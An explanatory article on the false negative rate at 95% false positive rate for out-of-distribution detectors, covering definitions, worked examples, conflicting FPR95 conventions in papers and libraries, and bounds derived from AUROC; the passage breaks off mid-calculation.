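# False negative rate at 95% false positive rate: measuring the outliers a detector confidently accepts

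## How an outlier detector decides and the two ways it errs

An outlier detector runs beside a machine-learning model and rejects inputs unlike those in the model's training data. Researchers mostly call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and much of their work on it concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The false negative rate at 95% false positive rate is the share of outliers that a detector accepts even when it is strict enough to reject 95% of normal inputs.

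An *inlier* is an input from the distribution that supplied the training data, and an *outlier* is an input from any other distribution. Statisticians use "outlier" more loosely, for any data point far from the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two senses, since an odd data point may come from a sparse region of the training distribution. A blurred, badly lit photo of a cat is therefore still an inlier for a classifier whose training data included such photos. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) follows the usual division of outliers into far outliers, which have little in common with the known classes (such as a lorry, for a classifier of dog breeds), and near outliers, which resemble the known classes in meaning and are harder to detect (such as a wolf, for the same classifier).

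### Why a classifier always has an answer

An image classifier ends in a list of numbers called logits, one for each class in its training data. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each of them and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so all the probability must go to the K listed classes, which don't include "something else". It is easy to make images that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with high confidence, and *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale, 2015) attributes this to the closed list of classes.

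Softmax also discards information, because only the differences between logits affect the result. If a classifier of cats and dogs computes a logit of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, cat gets a probability of 0.98. It gets the same probability if the logits are −1 and −5, although both are far lower. Li and colleagues give the example that such a classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

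An obvious fix is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with a small network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The fix therefore depends on knowing in advance what sort of outlier will appear.

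Outliers can be ordinary cases that are too rare to train on. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs of skin conditions from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. An earlier classifier covered the 26 most common conditions, which made up around 80% of the cases in its data. The rest were spread over hundreds of rarer conditions, with too few cases of each to train a classifier on. The paper treats the 26 as inliers and 199 rare conditions, some with a single recorded case, as outliers. Without a detector, the classifier would label a patient with one of the 199 as having one of the 26.

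### From a score to a decision

A detector assigns each input a number, the *outlier score*, and compares it with a *threshold*. If the score is above the threshold, the detector rejects the input. Otherwise it accepts the input, and the classifier's label stands.

One of the simplest scores comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, who took the largest of the softmax probabilities and found that it tends to be lower for outliers than for inliers. To make a higher number mean "more outlying", one subtracts it from 1:

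outlier score = 1 − largest softmax probability

A classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits. For one photograph, the probabilities of these classes are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. The outlier score is one minus the largest probability, or 0.04. For a second photograph, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so the score is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.30, the detector accepts the first photograph and rejects the second. The score is calculated only from the probabilities, so the first photograph could actually show a cat or an aeroplane, and the second could show a fox or a half-hidden cat.

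*Igeood* (2022) states the same rule in terms of confidence, flagging any input whose largest probability is at or below a cut-off. It also notes that raw softmax probabilities usually put nearly all the weight on one class, which weakens the score. Inliers and outliers then both score close to 0. A threshold of 0.30 therefore has no meaning by itself, and one has to choose the threshold from the spread of real inliers' scores.

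Other detectors compute the score differently but still compare it with a threshold. Some measure how far the network's internal features for an input lie from the features of the training data. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) gave the network an extra output trained to estimate the network's confidence. Li and colleagues still consider the maximum softmax score highly competitive with its successors.

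Outliers are what the detector looks for, so they are the positive class, in the sense in which a medical test is positive. Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Detector rejects the input | Detector accepts the input |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | True positive (TP): a caught outlier | False negative (FN): a missed outlier |
| Inlier | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN): normal operation |

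The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of inliers that the detector rejects, FP / (FP + TN). The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of outliers that it accepts, FN / (FN + TP). Each rate has its own denominator, so neither changes just because outliers become more or less common. Some papers make inliers, rather than outliers, the positive class. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) draws attention to this mismatch.

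Measuring the false positive rate requires only inliers, and whoever trained the classifier usually has plenty of them. The false negative rate is harder to measure because it requires outliers, and nobody has a sample of the ones that will arrive after deployment. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold on inliers, or on a separate set of outliers not used in the final test, and then keeping it fixed. Benchmarks often use a new threshold for each set of outliers, which a deployed system cannot do.

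### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes a detector stricter, so it catches more outliers but also rejects more inliers. An invented test with nine inputs illustrates this tradeoff. Detector A gives the five inliers scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, and the four outliers scores of 0.03, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60.

| Threshold | Inliers rejected (FPR) | Outliers accepted (FNR) |
|---|---|---|
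| 0.55 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.25 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.15 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.04 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.01 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.25 is worthwhile because it catches two more outliers and adds one false alarm. Lowering it further to 0.04 adds three more false alarms and catches no more outliers, because the one remaining outlier scores 0.03.

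Real detectors have the same trade-off, and their error rates depend heavily on the outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the maximum softmax score, on a network whose inliers were the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes of animals and vehicles. One set of outliers was street-view pictures of house numbers. With a threshold that rejected 5% of the inliers, the detector accepted 50.9% of the house numbers. With a stricter threshold that rejected 19.6% of the inliers, it accepted 17.0%. For another set of outliers, shrunken images from ImageNet, it accepted 4.3% and 0.5% at the same two thresholds. DeVries and Taylor warn that a small change in threshold can sometimes greatly alter a detector's quality.

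The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of outliers caught, which is 1 − FNR, against the share of inliers rejected, across all thresholds. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector rejects nothing, to the top right, where it rejects everything. An uninformative score gives the diagonal between these corners, where, for example, rejecting 30% of the inliers catches 30% of the outliers. Detector A's curve rises to 75% of outliers caught at a false positive rate of 20%, then stays flat until the false positive rate reaches 80%.

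The area under this curve, the *AUROC*, summarizes it in one number. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted it because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier, so a random score gives 50% and a perfect one 100%. Detector A's five inliers and four outliers form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The outlier at 0.03 scores higher than one inlier, the outlier at 0.30 scores higher than four, and the outliers at 0.50 and 0.60 each score higher than all five. The outlier therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%.

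The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when outliers get low scores. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the largest probability averaged 91%, which gives an average outlier score of 0.09. The AUROC was still 90% because most of the digits scored even lower.

### What happens after each error

The system does not process a rejected input automatically. It can ask a person to decide, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest, or abstain and defer to a clinician, as Roy and colleagues propose for skin conditions. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) mentions that the model can also go on to learn the new category. Rejecting an inlier causes a delay, a cruder fallback or an unnecessary human check, and these problems grow with the false positive rate. A detector that rejects everything misses no outliers but leaves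 the model with no inputs to process. When a person checks a rejected inlier, though, they discover the false alarm.

The classifier labels an accepted outlier like any other input, with no warning that the label may be unreliable. If the true class is not among the classifier's options, the label must be wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe classifiers as failing silently, and give the example of a medical model whose wrong diagnoses nobody flags for review. With the maximum softmax score, the outlier score is the classifier's confidence with the order reversed, so an accepted outlier with a lower score has a more confident wrong label.

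Suppose that of 1,000 patients, in roughly the proportions of the skin data, 800 have a common condition and 200 have a rare one. With made-up rates of 10% for false positives and 25% for false negatives, a detector would send 80 patients with common conditions to a clinician unnecessarily and let the classifier mislabel 50 patients with rare ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. Roy and colleagues added to the usual metrics a cost matrix meant to approximate the clinical consequences.

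Where those 50 patients' scores lay cannot be determined from the count or from the AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three detectors with the same AUROC of 84.7%. With thresholds that accept 95% of inliers, one detector missed 46% of the outliers and another missed 80%. Even the number of misses at a given threshold does not show what kind of misses they are.

Suppose detector B gives the five inliers of the invented test the same scores as detector A does, and gives the four outliers 0.12, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. Like detector A, it ranks 15 of the 20 inlier-outlier pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%. At a threshold of 0.25, detector B looks worse because it misses two outliers, while detector A misses one. But detector B's misses are borderline, and lowering the threshold to 0.11 catches both with one extra false alarm. Detector A's single miss scores lower than four of the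 five inliers, so any threshold that catches it also rejects those four.

Misses like detector A's occur in practice. Li and colleagues studied a network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet and found that its uncertainty on one class of striped textures was indistinguishable from its uncertainty on inliers. An AUROC averages over all pairs of inputs, so it doesn't show whether the outliers a detector misses are borderline cases or get scores typical of inliers.

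## What the false negative rate at 95% false positive rate measures

The false negative rate (FNR) at 95% false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold rejects 95% of inliers. At this threshold, the detector accepts only the 5% of inliers that it ranks as most normal, so the outliers it misses are those that score lower than almost all inliers.

This threshold separates outliers that the detector confidently accepts from borderline ones. It is too strict for practical use because it rejects 19 of every 20 normal inputs. But an outlier accepted at this threshold is also accepted at every more lenient one, including any that a working system is likely to use.

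### Definition and computation

Let s(x) be the outlier score of an input x and t the threshold, so that the detector rejects x if s(x) > t. The two error rates are then probabilities:

FPR(t) = P[s(inlier) > t]

FNR(t) = P[s(outlier) ≤ t]

Let t* be the threshold at which FPR(t*) = 0.95. The measure is the other error rate at the same threshold:

FNR at 95% FPR = P[s(outlier) ≤ t*]

Since 95% of inliers score above t*, it is the 5th percentile of the inlier scores. The computation has three steps:

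1. Score every inlier in the test set and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Put the threshold at the 5th percentile. With 1,000 inliers, this is the 50th lowest score.
3. Count the outliers that score at or below the threshold, and divide by the number of outliers.

In Python, with the NumPy library, this takes two lines:

```
threshold = np.quantile(inlier_scores, 0.05)
fnr_at_95_fpr = np.mean(outlier_scores <= threshold)
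```

The inliers should be images the network did not train on. Networks are usually more confident about their training images, so a threshold set using those images would be too low, and the detector would reject more than 95% of new inliers.

The outliers are used only in the last step, so the same threshold works for any number of outlier sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for outlier detectors, uses 9,000 CIFAR-10 images as test inliers and compares them with six sets of outliers. For all six, the threshold would be the 450th lowest inlier score.

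### A worked example

Twenty inliers have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20. Ten outliers have the scores 0.5, 12.5, 16.5, 18.5, 21, 23, 25, 30, 34 and 40.

Five per cent of 20 is 1, so the threshold is the lowest inlier score, which is 1. The detector accepts that inlier and rejects the other 19. Only one outlier, at 0.5, scores at or below the threshold, so the FNR at 95% FPR is 1/10, or 10%. (NumPy interpolates between the two lowest inlier scores and puts the threshold at 1.95, which gives the same count.)

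More familiar measures give very different numbers for the same scores. *Conventional FPR95* is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of inliers. Accepting 19 of the 20 inliers requires a threshold of 19. The detector then also accepts the outliers at 0.5, 12.5, 16.5 and 18.5, so conventional FPR95 is 40%. Three of these four are fairly ordinary misses, because a threshold of 12 would catch them while rejecting 8 of the 20 inliers. To catch the outlier at 0.5, the detector would have to reject every inlier.

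One can also fix the share of outliers caught and measure the share of inliers the detector must reject. With ten outliers, catching at least 95% means catching all ten. The threshold must then be below 0.5, which rejects 100% of the inliers.

The AUROC is 0.83, because the outlier scores higher than the inlier in 166 of the 200 pairs (0 + 12 + 16 + 18 + 6 × 20).

All of these numbers come from the same ROC curve. The FNR at 95% FPR comes from the right-hand end, where the detector rejects 95% of inliers. The curve's height there is 90%, and the measure is the remaining 10%. Conventional FPR95 comes from the left-hand end. When the detector rejects 5% of inliers, the height is 60%, so FPR95 is 40%.

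### Why a random score gives 5%

An uninformative score has a diagonal ROC curve, so rejecting 95% of inliers also rejects 95% of outliers and misses the other 5%. Rejecting 95% of all inputs at random gives the same result.

A value above 5% means that outliers are more likely than inliers to be among the inputs the detector ranks as most normal. Dividing the value by 5% gives the ratio. In the worked example, an outlier is twice as likely as an inlier to pass the strict threshold (10% against 5%), so if outliers and inliers were equally common, two thirds of the inputs that passed would be outliers. The ROC curve is below the diagonal at this point, even though the AUROC of 0.83 looks respectable.

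If the true value is above 5%, the detector has ranked some of the outliers the wrong way round, however closely they resemble inliers. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible score for this task is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an input is among outliers divided by how probable it is among inliers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more outliers at any given false positive rate. Rejecting 95% of inputs at random misses only 5% of outliers on average, so the likelihood ratio cannot do worse than 5%, and it would give exactly 5% if outliers were indistinguishable from inliers. A measured value can also exceed 5% by chance, especially in a test with only ten outliers, where a single miss gives a rate of 10%.

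### Two quantities called FPR95

Papers on outlier detection usually report conventional FPR95. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists it with AUROC among the common metrics for image tasks, and describes it as the proportion of outliers mistaken for inliers. The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The name treats inliers as the positive class, so a true positive is an accepted inlier and a false positive is an accepted outlier. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define it this way in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ODIN. If outliers are the positive class instead, the accepted outliers are false negatives.

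Other papers use the same name but make outliers the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of inliers that the detector rejects when it detects 95% of outliers. In the worked example, this version is 100%, while conventional FPR95 is 40%. Zhang and colleagues make outliers positive. So does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, although it cites Liang and colleagues for the metric. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) makes inliers positive, so both definitions are still in use.

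The confusion goes back several years. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) sorted earlier papers by which class each treated as positive. They found that the papers cite one another but switch between the two calculations without any note of the change, so they reported both for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on their own photographs of ships and buoys.

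Their results show that the choice of positive class can change how good a method looks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a conventional FPR95 of 51.7%. Training with artificial outliers (VOS) reduced it to 24.0%, an improvement of about 28 points. With outliers as the positive class, the same two networks scored 30.8% and 27.7%, an improvement of about 3 points. On the ship photographs, the improvement was 22 points conventionally and 4 points with outliers as the positive class. VOS greatly reduced the number of outliers that pass a lenient threshold, but hardly changed how many inliers one must reject to catch nearly all the outliers.

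Mixing the two meanings within one table can mislead readers. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) state that they treat outliers as positive because the papers they compare against do so. But their table includes ODIN's published figures, such as 25.5% for Tiny ImageNet and 17.6% for pictures of scenes, with CIFAR-10 as inliers. Liang and colleagues calculated those figures with inliers as positive, so they are shares of outliers accepted. The new method's results of 1.91% and 1.5% are, by the stated definition, shares of inliers rejected. The new method is probably better, since its AUROC for Tiny ImageNet is 99.5% and ODIN's is 92.1%, but the two FPR95 columns measure different errors.

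Naming both classes removes the ambiguity. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) writes conventional FPR95 as FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where "S-OOD" means inputs from new classes and "ID" means inliers. A reader can tell from this notation that the metric measures the share of S-OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts, at a threshold set on ID inputs.

*In or Out?* (2023) defines a family of metrics that includes the FNR at 95% FPR. Its "FPR@TPRQ" is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts Q% of inliers. Setting Q to 5 gives the FNR at 95% FPR, while 95 gives the conventional FPR95, which the paper uses and describes as the most common choice. Searches of preprints and the web for "FNR95", "FNR at 95% FPR" and "FPR at 5% TPR" found no paper that reports the FNR at 95% FPR. It therefore has no standard name, and anyone who reports it should define it in full.

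If a paper doesn't define its metric clearly, the value for a random score helps to identify it:

| Quantity | How one sets the threshold | What one counts | Random score | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR at 95% FPR | Detector rejects 95% of inliers | Outliers accepted | 5% | 10% |
| Conventional FPR95 | Detector accepts 95% of inliers | Outliers accepted | 95% | 40% |
| FPR95 with outliers positive | Detector catches 95% of outliers | Inliers rejected | 95% | 100% |

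*OOD-RL-Bench* gives a random detector's score as about 0.95. Where a paper doesn't give this score, one can look for a detector with an AUROC close to 50%. If that detector scores around 95% on the unknown metric, the metric is one of the two FPR95s. If it scores around 5%, the metric could be the FNR at 95% FPR. This check doesn't distinguish between the two FPR95s, because a random detector scores 95% on both. To distinguish them, one needs to know which class the paper treats as positive.

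### What software functions return

Function names in software are also a poor guide to what the functions calculate. Two libraries can compute the FNR at 95% FPR, but neither does so by default.

The Python library oodeel detects outliers. According to its *Metrics*, a user can request a metric by joining the name of one rate, a percentage and the name of another rate. The code treats outliers as positive, so the string "fnr95fpr" requests the FNR at 95% FPR. To save time, the function tries only every fourth score as a threshold and uses the first at which the FPR drops below 95%. This makes almost no difference in a test with thousands of inputs. In the worked example, it picks a threshold that rejects only 80% of inliers, though the FNR is still 10%. The default metric, "fpr95tpr", is the share of inliers rejected when the detector catches about 95% of outliers.

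The other is SecML, a library for machine-learning security. Melis's *Source code for secml.ml.peval.metrics.c_metric_fnr_at_fpr* provides a function that computes the FNR at any chosen FPR, 1% by default. With the FPR set to 0.95 and outliers labelled as 1, the function returns 10% for the worked example. If a user instead labels inliers as 1 and reverses the scores to match, it returns the share of inliers rejected when the detector accepts 95% of outliers, which is 0% in the example. "FNR at 95% FPR" is therefore as ambiguous as "FPR95" unless one says which class is positive.

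Like papers, software libraries differ in which class they treat as positive when calculating FPR95. pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*) labels outliers as 1, so its "FPR95TPR" is the share of inliers misclassified. Its documentation refers to the ODIN paper, which calculates the share of outliers misclassified. The detectors library labels inliers as 1, so its "fpr_at_0.95_tpr" is conventional FPR95. Torch Uncertainty's function for models that label each pixel of an image (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.segmentation.seg_fpr95*) lets the user specify the positive class, so it can return either quantity.

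The library probably has a function for the "false negative rate at a given true positive rate", with a default of 95%. This number is almost meaningless, despite its similar name to the FNR at 95% FPR. If both rates use the same positive class, they add up to 100%, because every positive input is either caught or missed. A true positive rate of at least 95% therefore means a false negative rate of at most 5%, however bad the detector is. Someone who mistook this number for the FNR at 95% FPR would conclude that every detector is at least as good as a random score.

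| Function | Positive class | Result for the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| oodeel, "fnr95fpr" | Outliers | 10% |
| Melis, FNR at an FPR of 0.95 | Class labelled 1 | 10% if outliers are 1, 0% if inliers are |
| oodeel, "fpr95tpr" | Outliers | 100% |
| pytorch-ood, "FPR95TPR" | Outliers | 100% |
| detectors, "fpr_at_0.95_tpr" | Inliers | 40% |
| probly, FNR at 95% TPR | Outliers | 0% |

These results come from working through the published code by hand or, for probly, from its documentation. Running any other function on the thirty scores of the worked example is a quick way to check it. If the function requires higher scores for inliers, the scores need a minus sign.

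### Bounds from published results

Papers don't report the FNR at 95% FPR, but the conventional FPR95 and AUROC values they do report limit what it can be. Let m be the FNR at 95% FPR, F the conventional FPR95, and A the AUROC, all written as fractions.

The simplest limit is that m can't exceed F. The threshold for m is the 5th percentile of inlier scores, and the threshold for F is the 95th. Any outlier that scores below the lower threshold also scores below the higher one, so:

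m ≤ F

The AUROC gives another limit. The area above the ROC curve is 1 − A, and it equals the average FNR over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. The FNR can only fall or stay level as the detector becomes stricter. It is therefore at least m for every false positive rate up to 0.95, so the area must be at least 0.95 × m:

1 − A ≥ 0.95m, and therefore m ≤ (1 − A) / 0.95

In the worked example, this gives (1 − 0.83) / 0.95, or 17.9%, while the true value is 10%. An AUROC of at least 95.25% guarantees that m is at most 5%, so the detector is at least as good as a random score at this threshold.

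Combining the two published figures gives a tighter limit. For false positive rates up to 0.05, the FNR is at least F. Between 0.05 and 0.95, it is at least m. Adding the two parts of the area gives:

1 − A ≥ 0.05F + 0.90m, and therefore m ≤ (1 − A − 0.05F) / 0.90

The table applies these limits to results that Liang and colleagues published for DenseNet and Wide ResNet networks. "Softmax" is the maximum softmax score, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

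| Network and inliers | Outliers | Detector | FPR95 | AUROC | Highest possible m, from AUROC | Highest possible m, from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | Softmax | 34.7% | 95.3% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | ODIN | 4.3% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | Softmax | 82.2% | 70.4% | 31.2% | 28.3% |
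| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | Softmax | 99.2% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 11.9% |

In the top row, the detector accepts more than a third of the outliers at the usual threshold, but at most 3.3% of them can be among its most normal-looking inputs. In the bottom row, conventional FPR95 is 99.2%, worse than the 95% of a random score. Yet no more than 11.9% of the noise images can score as low as the most normal 5% of inliers, so most of them must score in the middle of the inliers' range. A detector can therefore have a very bad conventional FPR95 but a fairly low FNR at 95% FPR.

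The limits give little information about a weak detector. In the third row, m could be anywhere from 0 to 28.3%, which includes values much better and much worse than random.

A lower limit follows from the same area. The FNR is at most 1 for false positive rates up to 0.95, and at most m beyond that:

1 − A ≤ 0.95 + 0.05m, and therefore m ≥ 1 − A / 0.05

The lower limit on the false negative rate at 95% false positive rate is above zero only if the AUROC is below 5%, which means that the detector ranks almost all outliers as more normal than almost all inliers. With an AUROC of 2%, for example, the false negative rate must be at least 60%. For ordinary detectors, the lower limit is zero. We can therefore conclude from a high published AUROC that few outliers rank among the most normal inputs, but if the AUROC is mediocre, we need the scores themselves or the full ROC curve to find out whether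 many do.

The limit m ≤ F holds only for conventional FPR95. Suppose that 97 of 100 outliers score higher than every inlier, and the other three score lower than every inlier. The detector can catch 97% of outliers without rejecting any inliers, so FPR95 with outliers positive is 0%, but the FNR at 95% FPR is 3%. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 results are not an upper limit on m.

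They do show whether m is above or below 5%. If a detector can catch 95% of outliers while rejecting no more than 95% of inliers, it misses at most 5% of outliers at a false positive rate of 95%. If it has to reject more than 95% of inliers, it misses more than 5%. This works for a single set of outliers but not for an average over several, because the average can be low even when one set has a value of 100%. The limits based on A and F do hold for averages, because they are linear.

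### Only the order of the scores matters

The FNR at 95% FPR depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs. Replacing every score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing, moves the 5th percentile of the inlier scores from t* to g(t*), and the same outliers remain at or below it. In the worked example, squaring all the scores leaves the lowest inlier score at 1 and changes the lowest outlier score from 0.5 to 0.25, and the result is still 10%. As Paplhám and colleagues note, AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR have the same property, because they depend on the scores only through the ROC curve.

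The FNR at 95% FPR depends only on how the detector ranks inputs, so reducing it requires changing that ranking. People often recalibrate a classifier's probabilities so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. If the recalibration applies one increasing function to the confidence of every input, it can make the confidences more accurate, but an outlier that ranked among the most normal inputs will still rank there. Setting a better threshold doesn't change the ranking either.

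Some methods described as recalibration do change this metric. *Temperature scaling* divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. For two classes, this preserves the order of the inputs by confidence, but for three or more it may not. Suppose one input has logits 4, 2 and 2, and another has logits 4, 3 and −10. With T = 1, their largest probabilities are 0.79 and 0.73, so the first input looks more normal. With T = 10, they are 0.38 and 0.46, so the order reverses. ODIN relies partly on this effect. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 1,000, together with small changes to the input image, to separate outliers from inliers.

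The measure uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how confident the detector is in absolute terms. The most normal 5% of inliers might have confidences above 99.99% in one classifier and above 70% in another, but an outlier that ranks among them counts the same in both. Other measures depend on the size of the scores. For example, the pytorch-ood library also computes AUTC, which rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and then averages the two error rates over all thresholds, so squaring the scores would change it.

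Tied scores can make it impossible to reject exactly 95% of inliers. Softmax probabilities are often so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1, which gives many inputs an outlier score of exactly 0. If 8% of inliers have this score, a threshold of 0 rejects 92% of inliers, and any lower threshold rejects all of them. Calculating the scores from the logits with more decimal places avoids most such ties. Otherwise, one can break the ties at random or interpolate between the two nearest points on the ROC curve.

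The choice can completely change the result, as in the extreme case where a detector gives every input the same score. Melis's function interpolates along the diagonal and returns 5%, the value for a random score. For the same scores, oodeel's function finds no threshold with an FPR below 95% until the end of the curve, where the detector accepts everything, so the function returns 100%.

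## Theory: why a confidently accepted outlier is dangerous and how the measure exposes it

The FNR at 95% FPR is the share of outliers that a detector still misses when it rejects 95% of inliers. The measure matters for safety because the usual remedies do not prevent these misses.

### Why these misses survive

A stricter threshold, the usual remedy for a missed outlier, catches borderline ones such as those detector B missed in the earlier test. But to catch an outlier that scores lower than almost every inlier, the threshold would have to be so strict that it rejected nearly all normal inputs, and no operator who wants to use the model would accept that.

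The FNR at 95% FPR is therefore a lower bound on the share of outliers a detector misses at any threshold that accepts at least 5% of normal inputs. If the value is 3%, the detector misses at least 3% of outliers at every such threshold.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that confident errors are harmful because a rational user will have put few safeguards around predictions that look certain. For example, if a clinic has a doctor check only the diagnoses with a confidence below 80%, a wrong diagnosis at 99% gets no check. Maurer and Bennette built a search method that gives a reward of log(1/(1 − c)) for finding an error at confidence c, so an error at 99% counts twice as much as one at 90%.

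This step of the argument is strongest when the outlier score is based only on the classifier's confidence, with lower confidence giving a higher score, as with the maximum softmax score. A detector that measures distance from the training data could give a low score to an outlier that the classifier is unsure about, and a separate confidence check might then catch it.

Confident errors also tend to come in groups. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the training photographs show black dogs and white or brown cats. A classifier can separate these by colour alone, so it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence, and it will make the same mistake with every white dog. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Active learning, a common way to choose new training examples, has people label the inputs on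 which the model's confidence is lowest, so it misses the white dogs. The paper's method instead divides the confident predictions into groups of similar inputs and has a person label samples from each group.

This problem is worse for some classifiers than others. Maurer and Bennette compared confidence with accuracy for four classifiers trained on unrepresentative data. The gap was widest among the more confident predictions for two of them, one that judged book reviews after training on electronics reviews and one that sorted cats from dogs after training without black cats. For the other two, which classified sentences about films, the gap was widest at fairly low confidence.

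### Safeguards that use the same score

Many systems have more than one safeguard, but a second one adds little if it uses the same information as the first. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on industrial surfaces. It sends a sample to a person if the largest class probability is below 0.90, or if the two largest probabilities are less than 0.10 apart. Of 270 test samples, the first rule sent 237 to a person. The second rule applied to only four, all of them among those 237.

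The second rule can never reject a sample that the first accepts. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the largest is at least 0.90, the next is at most 0.10 and the gap between them is at least 0.80. An outlier with a confidence of 0.97 therefore passes both rules.

Language models can have the same weakness. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a widely deployed on-device language model whose confidence signal was nearly always at its maximum and didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The wording of a confident error didn't reveal that it was wrong either. No low-compute signal from a single answer helped identify errors, but generating several answers and checking whether they agreed did. That check takes more compute as the number of answers grows.

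A safeguard can also use information that the model never receives. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, flew a drone between obstacles while a fan produced wind of up to about 5 metres per second. The drone's network chose its manoeuvres from a depth image, which doesn't show wind, so no score based only on the network's output could have detected the change. Their detector measured how close the drone came to the obstacles over ten flights and compared the average with a limit calculated during training. It detected the strongest wind. However, the drone has to fly badly a few times before the detector has anything to measure.

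A confidently accepted outlier is most dangerous when no independent check follows. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, contrast two factory layouts. In one, a second, more accurate inspection catches defective products that the automatic test missed, so false alarms can be the greater concern. In the other, products that pass the automatic test leave the factory without further inspection.

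### A comparison of two detectors

An invented example shows how the usual metrics can favour the detector with more of these misses. Inlier scores follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is written N(0, 1). Two detectors, called P and Q here, differ only in how they score outliers:

- Detector P gives all outliers scores from N(2, 1).
- Detector Q gives 95% of outliers scores from N(3, 1), and the other 5% scores from N(−2, 1).

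Detector Q separates most outliers from inliers better than detector P does. But it scores one small group of outliers, perhaps the equivalent of the white dogs, lower than most inliers.

Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To find the AUROC, one needs the probability that an outlier scores higher than an inlier. The difference between two independent scores with standard deviation 1 has a standard deviation of √2, so:

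AUROC of P = Φ(2/√2) = 0.921

AUROC of Q = 0.95 × Φ(3/√2) + 0.05 × Φ(−2/√2) = 0.934 + 0.004 = 0.938

For conventional FPR95, the threshold is the 95th percentile of inlier scores, as in the definition that *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses. For a standard normal distribution, this is 1.645. The share of outliers at or below it is:

FPR95 of P = Φ(1.645 − 2) = 36.1%

FPR95 of Q = 0.95 × Φ(1.645 − 3) + 0.05 × Φ(1.645 + 2) = 8.3% + 5.0% = 13.3%

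Detector Q wins on both metrics. For the FNR at 95% FPR, the threshold is the 5th percentile, −1.645:

FNR at 95% FPR of P = Φ(−1.645 − 2) = 0.013%

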